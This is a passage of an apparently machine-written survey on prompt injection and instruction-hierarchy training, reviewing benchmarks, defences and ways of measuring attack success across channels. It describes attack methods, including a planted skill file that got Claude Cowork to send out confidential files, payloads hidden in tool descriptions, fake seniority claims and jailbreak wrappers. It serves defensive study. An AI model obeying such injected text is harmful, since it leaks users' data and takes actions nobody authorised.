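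A tester could measure how much the form of the input matters by giving one agent the same file as text and as a screenshot, with the same payload, task and tools. Testing the coding agent and the desktop agent as sold answers the more practical question of which product is easier to attack, but a gap in their results could come from the form of the input, the payload, the task or the tools.

The permissions around a model are also part of its attack surface. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the 2026 competition, yet researchers at PromptArmor used it to steal files days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can work in a user's folders. According to VentureBeat, they planted a document disguised as a skill in a folder of confidential files. An instruction hidden in the document got Claude to send the files out through Anthropic's API, which Cowork allowed, and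 no one had to approve the transfer.

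## Training models to rank their sources

In the paper that proposed the instruction hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues also introduced a way to train models to follow it. They built some training examples in which the instructions at different ranks are compatible and others in which they conflict.

To make the first kind, they had a model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish". They split up each request, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as though the system message had contained the whole request. This teaches a model to keep following lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. In the second kind, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If the system message asks for a Spanish translation and the user's message is an order to print a certain phrase,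 the model should translate the order into Spanish. When no such answer was possible, the model learned to refuse.

The training treated channels differently from the start. In an open-ended application such as an email assistant, it taught the model to follow some instructions in the user's message and ignore others, but to ignore every instruction in a web page.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had only the general part of the training. Resistance improved on all their main tests, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had kept out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections from tools other than a browser. However, the trained model refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to provoke this mistake. One consisted of innocent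 questions about the system message, and the other of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text.

### Early tests of the ranking

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, each in three versions. The first version put all the instructions in a single user message, to measure whether the model could do the task. The second spread compatible instructions over several ranks, and the third made them conflict. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 with the single message to 70.0 with conflicts. Qwen2 72B, the best open model under conflict, fell from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o's lead probably comes from OpenAI's hierarchy training.

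The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the tasks with conflicts.

| Model | User contradicts a formatting rule | User attacks a password check | Tool result contains an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 91.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8 | 46.6 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 35.8 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3 | 24.4 | 14.0 |

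No channel was consistently the weakest. GPT-4o's scores in the first two columns differ by 42 points, even though the conflicting text came from the user in both, so what an instruction asks for can matter as much as the channel it arrives through.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used even simpler conflicts, such as a system message that required at least 300 words and a user request for fewer than 50. The six models they tested obeyed such rules 74.8–90.8% of the time when given only one. When the user's rule contradicted the system's, the models followed the system's rule in only 9.6–45.8% of cases. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 45.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 40.8%.

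Later experiments with the same conflicts suggest that a claim of seniority can influence a model more than the role label does. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message's rule over the user's in 6.8% of cases. When the user's message contained both rules and attributed one to a senior person and the other to a junior one, such as a chief executive and an intern, the model followed the senior person's rule in 42.1% of cases.

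These models are now old, but the results show that a model could understand both instructions, have the correct role labels, and still obey the wrong instruction, which is the problem hierarchy training had to fix.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* is a dataset for training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. Guo and colleagues designed it to address three problems. A model may break a higher-ranked rule because the task is hard, rather than because it obeyed the wrong source. If another model does the scoring, the model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. A model can also avoid most violations by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

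The tasks are therefore very easy, and a short program can grade them. Each has a higher-ranked message with a rule, an empty slot for an attack in a lower-ranked message, and a Python function that checks the reply. Some tasks have one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in valid JSON. Others combine two to six rules, or require the model to find a fact in a message and report it in a strict format. In a final group, the model fails if it refuses a request that looks forbidden but isn't, for instance because the higher-ranked message says the password is not confidential.

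A language model drafted the tasks, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the tasks whose grader sorted the samples correctly, and then checked them by hand.

At each step of training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes new attacks. It reads the higher-ranked rule, tries an attack on the current version of the model in training, and revises the text based on the result until it stops or runs out of attempts. The final attack goes into the slot, the model in training answers several times, and the grader scores each answer. The attacks get harder as the model improves because they are always developed against its latest version.

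Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows how often the model resisted the lower-ranked instruction in several of these tests. TensorTrust is a collection of attacks from an online game about guarding a password.

| Test | Conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | System and user | 84% | 95% |
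| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | System and developer | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust | System and user | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust | Developer and user | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's prompt-injection test | Injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Hierarchy conflicts and injections | 88% | 91% |

The training protected developer messages from users about as well as it protected system messages. It did not improve how models handled conflicts between system and developer messages, so an attacker who can write in the developer message faces the same resistance as before.

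The largest gain was against prompt injection, where the success rate of OpenAI's own attacks fell from 56% to zero. However, those attacks were a fixed set, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only three points. The main text also doesn't state how many of the training conflicts placed the attack in a tool result, so the fall could come from training in that channel, in other channels, or both.

A harder test used the same kinds of task as in training, with 127 paid attackers who could revise their text after each failure. They broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, and the attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker model's success rate kept climbing, so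 the defence slows a determined attacker but does not stop one.

The training didn't make the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its score on permitted requests rose from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in training and fell from 91% to 90% on TensorTrust. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

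A developer who looked only at attack success rates would have chosen the worse model, because training without permitted requests slightly raised average resistance to attacks, from 94.1% to 95.7%. It also lowered the score on permitted requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Training on user conflicts alone

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models only on system and user messages, so their findings show how far the training carries over to tool results.

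The researchers started with 7,192 prompts whose system message set a rule that a program could check. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the users' requests to conflict with the rule. In one example, the system message requires eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. The models learned to reason about how the system message and the user's request related before answering, and earned a reward if the answer passed the check.

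The table shows Qwen3 8B's results on IHEval's conflicts. The results in both columns are with a prompt reminding the model that the system message takes precedence.

| Conflicts tested | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Multi-turn conversations with a user | 40.6% | 84.5% |
| Tool results | 33.3% | 38.7% |

Training on single user messages more than doubled the score in longer conversations with a user, but added only five points for tool results. This result, from one small model, is the clearest evidence here that a model can learn to rank system text above user text without learning to rank user text above tool text.

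The same model also resisted jailbreaks better when the system message contained safety rules. Success on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, fell from 64.1% to 41.3%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 99.2% to 97.6%. Guo and colleagues criticise this kind of training data as more prone to over-refusal and less adversarial than theirs. The over-refusal criticism doesn't fit these figures well, but it does fit a version of the experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B without letting it reason. Jailbreaks against that model succeeded 0.15% of the time, and it answered only 12.8% of the harmless requests.

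Newer models may gain less from this training. For Qwen3.6 35B, the reminder in the prompt raised the IHEval conflict score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training raised it only to 92.5%.

### Scores for users and tools in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each five times. On average, the models followed the higher-ranked source in 84.6% of conflicts where a user contradicted the system message, and in 69.6% of those where a tool result contained an instruction the user never authorised.

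A model's score against users can be a poor predictor of its score against tool results. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool results, while Qwen3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 did better against tool results, with a perfect score compared to 93.1% against users.

The two parts of the benchmark use different texts, so they aren't a matched comparison. But the benchmark sorts the texts by the requirement at stake, and five of these categories appear in both parts.

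| Requirement | User conflicts with system | Tool result conflicts with user | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and language of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% | −34.7 |
| Accurate and complete content | 84.5% | 66.7% | −17.8 |
| No unauthorised disclosure | 82.0% | 80.3% | −1.7 |
| Only permitted tool actions | 71.0% | 77.7% | +6.7 |
| Only permitted inputs to tools | 91.5% | 76.7% | −14.8 |

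Most of the difference comes from instructions that do little damage, such as answering in another language. A model can follow these and still finish the user's task, which also made instructions more successful in Fisher's experiment. The difference almost disappears for disclosure. An overall score for resistance to tool results is therefore a poor measure of resistance to the attacks that worry developers most.

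System-message warnings about tool results helped some models much more than others. The average rose from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with a detailed one. With the detailed warning, Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. Some models seem able to handle a tool result properly once the system message labels it untrusted, while others don't.

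### Long conversations and many ranks

A model can detect a conflict between instructions and still fail to follow the higher-ranked one. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma 4 31B a system message that allowed only English, then had the user ask for the previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one harmless exchange between the two instructions, and never with eight. When the researchers asked directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, the model detected the conflict almost every time.

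They used reasoning traces to sort failures into three types. A model can overlook the relevant instruction, misjudge which instruction takes priority, or judge correctly but still write a reply that breaks the rule. In an example of the last type, the model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret access code, then wrote a reply that described the system message in pseudocode and included the access code.

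The system message comes first and tool results accumulate after it, so in a long agent session, a rule in the system message can be very far from an attack in a tool result. A gap between channels measured in a short test may therefore not hold in a long session.

Kariyappa and Suh addressed this by having the same model check for conflicts as a separate task. Checking the finished draft cut violations of formatting and similar rules by 81–99% on three models, but added 48% to the typical response time. Against attackers who revised their text, the better of their two checks cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.3 by only 45%.

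Zeng and colleagues instead change the model's calculations as it runs. Their method finds the parts of the model where the lower-ranked text has more influence on the next word, then strengthens the higher-ranked text's influence there and weakens the other's. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the share of replies that followed the system message's rule rose from 4.9% to 92.0%. The method doesn't depend on the model identifying who is speaking, but something else has to identify the two conflicting passages.

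Real applications may also need more than four ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from IHEval's) presents a benchmark of 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. Each instruction has a number, and models are told to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

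Those scores understate how well the models follow individual instructions, because a model passes a task only if it gets every instruction right. The coding tasks have six winning instructions on average. A model that satisfied each one 87% of the time, independently, would pass about 43% of the tasks ($0.87^6 \approx 0.43$). A better sign of difficulty is the drop in accuracy when the researchers added ranks and conflicts but kept the number of winning instructions fixed. Going from 6 ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. All the competing instructions were in the same message, so these results measure how well a model applies a ranking rather than how much it trusts any channel.

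### What training should do to a channel gap

For an instruction that only the user may give, good training should widen the gap. Let $U$ be the compliance rate when the instruction is in the user's message and $T$ the rate when it is in a tool result. The effect of training on the gap is

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{after}}) - (T_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose a model forwards the inbox 80% of the time when the instruction comes from the user and 56% when it comes from a tool result. If training changes these rates to 80% and 0%, the gap goes from −24 to −80 points, and the model has learned to distinguish between the sources. If training changes them to 5% and 0%, the gap shrinks to −5 points, because the model has learned to avoid forwarding email regardless of the source. Both models would get a perfect score on a prompt-injection test.

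The main results for IH-Challenge include the success of injections but not how often the model follows the same instructions when they come from a user. The tests of permitted requests are a partial check, because they change the higher-ranked rule and leave the request in the same channel. They show that the model's response depends on whether a rule forbids the request, but not whether it depends on the source of the request.

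For content that a model should refuse to give anyone, training should bring the jailbreak success rate close to zero in every channel. Suppose a model writes malware 20% of the time when a user sends a certain jailbreak, and 1% of the time when the same text is in a tool result. The 19-point gap shows that the model usually ignores the request in the tool result because of where it came from. The 1% rate therefore overstates how reliably the model refuses to write malware, and an attacker can succeed more often by using a more trusted channel.

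Hierarchy training can hide this problem, because it lowers the success rate of attacks placed in tool results whether or not the model recognises the content as harmful. A tester therefore needs to use both kinds of request and report their results separately.

### When the system message is hostile

If training makes a model trust its system message more, an attacker who controls that message could do more damage. The evidence is mixed.

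Wallace and colleagues put their test jailbreaks in the system message, and their model still resisted them better after hierarchy training. Learning to obey the system message had therefore not overridden its refusals. But the trained model also refused more harmless requests that came with jailbreak text, so it may partly have learned to recognize text that looks like a jailbreak. A hostile system message that read like ordinary business instructions would be harder to recognize this way.

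The best evidence of harm comes from xAI. Grok 4.20 cooperated more with misuse when an audit overrode its system prompt, and xAI blamed this on having trained the model to follow system prompts.

Training can also make safety depend more on what the system message contains, because a model trained to follow system messages may also follow a harmful policy more closely. When the system message contained a safety policy, IH-Challenge training cut GPT-5-Mini's unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%. Zheng and colleagues' jailbreak results also depend on safety rules in the system message. Even before their training, leaving out those rules raised jailbreak success on Qwen3 8B from 70.5% to 86.7%.

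The listed tests for IH-Challenge all treat the higher-ranked instruction as legitimate, so they don't measure how hierarchy training affects a model's response to harmful system messages. A direct test would give the same harmful messages to a model before and after the training. It would need to include subtle messages as well as stock jailbreaks, since xAI's model resisted the stock ones.

### Channels with no clear rank

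The order of system, developer, user and tool ranks roles, but some channels don't fit neatly into one role. Tool descriptions are the most serious case. Wallace and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both include tool definitions in the system message, so training a model to obey system messages could make a poisoned description more effective. Training it to ignore instructions in tool results doesn't help, because a tool description isn't a tool result. This fits the matched test on AgentDojo in which GPT-5.4 never followed a payload in a tool result but often followed one in a tool description, although that test didn't examine the cause.

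Replies that an agent asks for have the opposite problem, because their label ranks too low. A model that ignored every instruction in tool results, as Wallace and colleagues trained theirs to do, could ignore its own user's answer when it arrived in one. McCauley and colleagues argue that a higher-ranked party can delegate authority to a tool, as when a system message tells an assistant to obey a permission checker. A document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool result. The model has to know which tool the system message refers to, and the role label doesn't include that information.

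Instruction files can rank highest or lowest, depending on whether the software loads them into the system message or the agent opens them with a tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* points out that coding agents already use several levels of instruction file, and that skills and tools come from sources with different levels of trust. A single role can also include people with different levels of authority, as when administrators and ordinary members of a group chat all write under the user label.

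Numbered ranks could express these differences if the agent's software assigned them by each text's source. In the benchmark, however, the numbers are ordinary text in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add a tag claiming a high rank. Imitated chat formatting already fools many models, so an imitated number probably would too unless the software removed it or used markers that outsiders can't produce. Small changes in the tags can also affect accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 8.4 points lower on the coding tasks when high numbers took priority instead of low ones.

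### Training on the same text in every channel

A more direct remedy would be to put the same text in several channels during training and reward a different response in each. If the text is an instruction to forward an email, training would reward the model for obeying it when it comes from the user and ignoring it when it appears in a tool result. But for a request to write malware, it would reward only refusal, whatever the channel.

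The first kind of example prevents the model from relying on wording. Suppose half of the examples put an instruction where the model should follow it and half put the same instruction where it should not. If the model looks only at the text, it follows the instruction with the same probability $q$ in both places, and its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No value of $q$ improves on 50%, so the model has to use information about the source to do better. The second kind of example stops the model from learning that any user request is acceptable.

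Parts of this idea already exist. Wallace and colleagues spread the pieces of a request over different ranks, but the correct answer was the same wherever a piece appeared. IH-Challenge varies whether a higher-ranked rule permits a request, which also makes the request's wording less informative. The closest attempt, in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a model on swapped system and user messages, but the model then relied on position instead. Zheng and colleagues propose training on conflicts between every pair of ranks, including user and tool, but haven't run it.

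Besides swapping the text, the training examples would therefore have to vary the position of each message and include text that imitates a more trusted role. Some examples should change only the label. Replies the agent asked for would need their own examples, because the correct response to them depends on the question as well as the label.

A good test of the result would be to leave one channel out of training. If a model trained on user messages and tool results also resisted poisoned tool descriptions, it would probably have learned something general about authority. The five-point gain on tool results in Zheng and colleagues' experiment is a reason to expect weaker generalization, and to include every channel an attacker can reach in the training data.

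## Comparing attack success rates between papers and deployments

Most published attack success rates come from a test of one channel. A developer who uses such a rate to choose a model for an agent that attackers reach through a different channel can end up with one of the models most vulnerable to attack. In the test by Syed and Yasaei, GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest attack success rate of ten models (12.2%) when the attack was in the user's message and the model had no tools, but the second highest (47.3%) when the attack came through a tool. Gemma 3 27B tied for the highest rate in chat (62.2%) and had the lowest through tools (25.2%).

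### When rankings change

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the chat and tool-side rates, the squared rank differences add up to 212.5, so $\rho$ is about −0.29. If the user-message condition has the same tools and scoring as the tool side, the sum is 112 and $\rho$ is about +0.32. Syed and Yasaei don't report these correlations, which are calculated here from their published rates. With only ten models, the rough 95% intervals run from −0.8 to +0.4 and from −0.4 to +0.8, so in either comparison the rankings could be opposed, unrelated or fairly similar.

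Of the 45 pairs of models, 28 rank in the opposite order when attacks arrive through tools instead of chat, and 17 still do when the tools and scoring are matched. Some of the reordering therefore comes from the tools and scoring rather than the channel. The matched user-message ranking doesn't measure only safety, because a model can score badly on it by doing what its user asks.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, moving a payload between a tool's result and its description in AgentDojo reversed the order of 35 of 78 pairs. The same test shows how much risk can be missed by testing only one channel. The average ASR was 37.5% in tool results, but 46.5% when counting the worse channel for each model and task area. The increase was only 1.4 points for the median model, but 65.8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4. Those were also the only two models with an ASR below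 10% in tool results, so a developer who tested only that channel and accepted anything under 10% would have chosen the two models with the largest increases.

### How the mix of attacks sets the average

An overall attack success rate is a weighted average. If $w_c$ is the share of attempts that arrive through channel $c$, and the shares add up to 1, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{overall}} = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{ASR}_c.$$

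In the 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 5.7% of sessions with direct attacks succeeded, 27.1% of those with indirect attacks, and 12.7% of all sessions. The formula gives the share of indirect attacks that would produce this average:

$$w_{\text{indirect}} = \frac{12.7-5.7}{27.1-5.7} \approx 0.33.$$

With the same models and the same success rate in each channel, the overall attack success rate would have been 7.8% if a tenth of the sessions had been indirect and 25.0% if nine tenths had been, even though the agents would have been equally secure.

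The mix of direct and indirect attacks can also change which kind of violation looks easiest to cause. Leaks of confidential information had a higher overall rate than prohibited actions, 17.1% against 15.9%. Direct attacks were better at causing leaks, and indirect attacks at causing prohibited actions. If half the sessions in each category had been indirect, prohibited actions would have had the higher rate, 20.5% against 18.8%.

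Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way when attackers choose their own channel. Suppose model A fails on 5% of direct attacks and 25% of indirect ones, and model B fails on 6% and 30%. If 60% of the attacks on A are indirect but only 20% of the attacks on B are, A's overall failure rate is 17% and B's is 10.8%, even though A is safer in both channels.

### Which channels benchmarks test

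MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, defines the scope of its October 2026 jailbreak test unusually clearly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), the attacker controls only the input prompt and sends one text-only message. The benchmark excludes agents, models with tools, longer conversations and images. Across eight open-weight models, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, a 7.57-point increase that MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap. This result applies to chatbots that people prompt directly and can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed against an agent that reads strangers' email.

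That average depends heavily on which models were tested. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have a mean gap of roughly zero, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

Benchmarks of prompt injection each tend to concentrate on one or two places where outside text arrives.

| Benchmark | Where the attack arrives |
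|---|---|
| AgentDojo, InjecAgent | Tool results |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions |
| Skill-Inject | Skill files |
| WASP | Web pages on Reddit and GitLab sites |
| LLMail-Inject | Emails to an assistant |
| IPIArena | Material read in tool use, coding and computer use |
| Sleeper Memory | Documents that plant entries in an agent's memory |

Even within a channel, benchmarks differ in how much of the input the attacker controls. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that most of each page in WASP is buttons and other elements that an attacker can't change. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an attack can take up much of what a tool returns.

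A channel's name also doesn't show whether the agent is supposed to trust it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *ChatInject*'s) reviewed nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that neither AgentDojo nor IPIArena specifies how far the system trusts the source of the attack. This matters because many defences restrict only what untrusted text can cause. If a company's assistant treats internal mail as trusted, an attack sent from a colleague's account escapes those restrictions, even though it arrives in the same inbox as one from a stranger. One benchmark in the review, DualView, focuses on attacks that reach trusted sources.

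A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues also sorted attacks by nine properties, such as whether an instruction is hidden from the user or takes effect only under some condition. They found no test in any of the nine benchmarks for 19 of the 144 possible pairings of these properties. Pairings of two uncommon properties were the worst covered, with 15 of 36 missing.

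*INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers more of an agent's environment. It combines 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, places attacks in both static and changing parts of the environment, and reports 41,824 runs on 19 models. In its tests, safety classifiers built for conversations worked poorly on attacks embedded in the environment. Chat results are therefore hard to generalize to agents for safeguards as well as for models.

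### System prompts, attempts and judges

Two tests of the same channel can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate comparable quantities and both measure them accurately. They liken comparing mismatched quantities to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate against the old drug's three-year rate, which would be invalid however many patients took part. Their description of the system under test includes the system prompt and the randomness settings.

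An ordinary system prompt can greatly change an attack's success rate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* used three methods to develop jailbreaks against seven open-weight models in their default state, then reran the same attack text under five system prompts that each gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One method's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under all five prompts.

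At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method. Some of those increases could be luck, because the highest of five rates will often beat a single rate by chance, but luck can't explain a rise of 56 points. No personality raised success rates consistently. The conscientious one produced the 56-point rise with one method, but on the same model it added only 4 points with a second method and nothing with the third.

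A system prompt can also lower an attack success rate by making the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated this from a real improvement with two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

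$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means it is more likely to refuse either kind. All 13 models had a lower $c$ with prompts that emphasised refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts that emphasised answering (0.55). The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

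With $d'$ held at 2.4, a typical value in their results, that change in $c$ would cut compliance with harmful requests from about 26% to 18% and raise refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 7%. Someone who saw only the compliance figures would think the model had become better at recognising harm. They have less evidence for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each faced only about 30 requests in this part of the study.

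The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on Vicuna 7B. DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested science fiction, succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each. A method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception got five replies and the rewording method got a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording method on 16%. The number of attempts is closer to equal in the second comparison, but the rewording method had only one starting point instead of five and still used extra calls to write its prompts.

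Repeating an attack can raise or lower its measured success rate, depending on how a paper counts the attempts. Many studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter rule, which requires an attack to keep working when the tester repeats it. If an attack works 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will almost always succeed, but all ten will succeed only 3% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$). Two papers could therefore report success rates of about 100% and 3% for the same attack on the same model.

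The choice of judge can matter just as much. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the replies of three small models with several judges. A check for common refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%). Qwen3 30B, which judged whether the reply gave specific and convincing help, counted 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest on every attack. A trained classifier counted 62.7% of the translation attacks as successes but none of the DeepInception attacks, while Qwen3 counted 37.3% of the DeepInception attacks.

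The rule for counting an attack as successful can still change how newer models rank. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a panel of five models to judge attacks on three Claude models. When one vote was enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 had a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%). When four votes were required for the same replies, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate (8.2% against 5.8%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

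Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. A method that searches through many versions of a prompt succeeded in 5.0% of all attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Excluding empty replies, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Counting empty replies as failed attacks makes sense for someone worried about harmful output, but the resulting rate is a poor measure of how the model behaves when it answers.

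### From a published rate to a deployment

Someone who wants to use a published rate first needs to list who can write to each channel. For the email assistant that received Bob's note, anyone can write to the tool results by sending an email. Only the developer can write the system message, unless the software builds it from files. Tool descriptions matter mainly when the developer installs tools from strangers rather than using the company's own. The calculation can leave out channels that outsiders can't reach, unless an attacker could reach them through a colleague's stolen account.

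The test and the product also need similar tools, system prompts and safeguards. In Syed and Yasaei's tests, attacks in the user's message succeeded 26 percentage points more often on average when the models had tools, so a success rate measured in chat is a poor starting point for estimating an agent's. Their tests also used no system prompt, which almost every product has. Safeguards are harder to allow for because their failures may overlap with the model's. If 10% of attacks fool a model and 10% get past a filter, the combined success rate is 1% only if the two failures are independent. It is still 10% if the filter misses exactly the attacks that fool the model.

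Once the developer has suitable rates for each channel, they can combine them in two ways. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 are no longer new, but their AgentDojo results show how much the combined rate depends on the method.

| Model | Tool results | Tool descriptions | Average, 10% of attacks in descriptions | Worst channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 15.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 50.1% | 54.9% |

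A company that writes its own tools and worries about incoming email needs only the column for tool results, where Gemini 3 Flash does much better. Gemini also has the lower average attack success rate as long as fewer than about 40% of attacks arrive in tool descriptions. But a stranger who publishes a tool can write both its description and its results, and would use whichever works. GPT-4.1 does better against that attacker, though both models do badly.

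The weighted average suits attacks that people spread widely without choosing a target, such as the same comment posted on thousands of pages. It estimates how many will succeed, provided that the weights match the attacks the product receives. I would use the success rate of the worst channel for anything an attacker might target deliberately, because the attacker chooses the channel and can switch as soon as the developer protects one. The harm from each success also matters. A poisoned system message can affect thousands of conversations, so a low rate there may be worse than a high rate for attacks that reach one user.

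Published tests rarely match a product closely enough to establish its attack success rate (ASR), so the developer should run some tests on the finished system. Earlier results for the same model can suggest which channel to test first. Choosing each model's weaker channel from its results in three of AgentDojo's task areas, then attacking only that channel in the fourth, gave an average ASR of 44.0%. Attacking only tool results gave 37.5%, and always choosing the weaker channel correctly would have given 46.5%. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the improvement over attacking only tool results includes zero. The researchers found no pattern that carried over to a new company's models, so results for one company's models are a poor guide to another's.

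A small test in which every attack fails is weak evidence that the true success rate is low. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes roughly 300 attempts without a success, and the result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Fixed text and attackers who adapt

Matched comparisons have a weakness as a guide to real attacks, because an attacker would rewrite the text to suit the channel. Syed and Yasaei acknowledge that their attacks are fixed and last only one turn, and that a model that at first discounts text from a channel may stop doing so after several turns.

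Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In Franco's tests, which put every attack in the user's prompt, fixed disguises such as encodings and split-up text succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A search method that revises its prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Testing only the fixed disguises would have made both models look nearly immune.

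Prompt injection shows a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks, all of which GPT-5.6 Luna resisted, and had another model write a variant of each. The new instructions took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and changed the content of an action or answer instead of adding a new action. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded (17.5%). The rewriting could change the user's task as well as the attack, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the attack's wording. But it shows that a score of zero on one set of attacks guarantees little about others in the same environment.

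The objection therefore holds for the size of the risk. But only a matched comparison can separate the channel's effect from the quality of the texts written for it.

A study could measure both by developing attacks for each channel, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and then testing every attack through both channels. The rates in this example are invented.

| Where the attacker developed the text | Tried in the user's message | Tried in a tool result |
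|---|---|---|
| User's message | 40% | 5% |
| Tool result | 30% | 25% |

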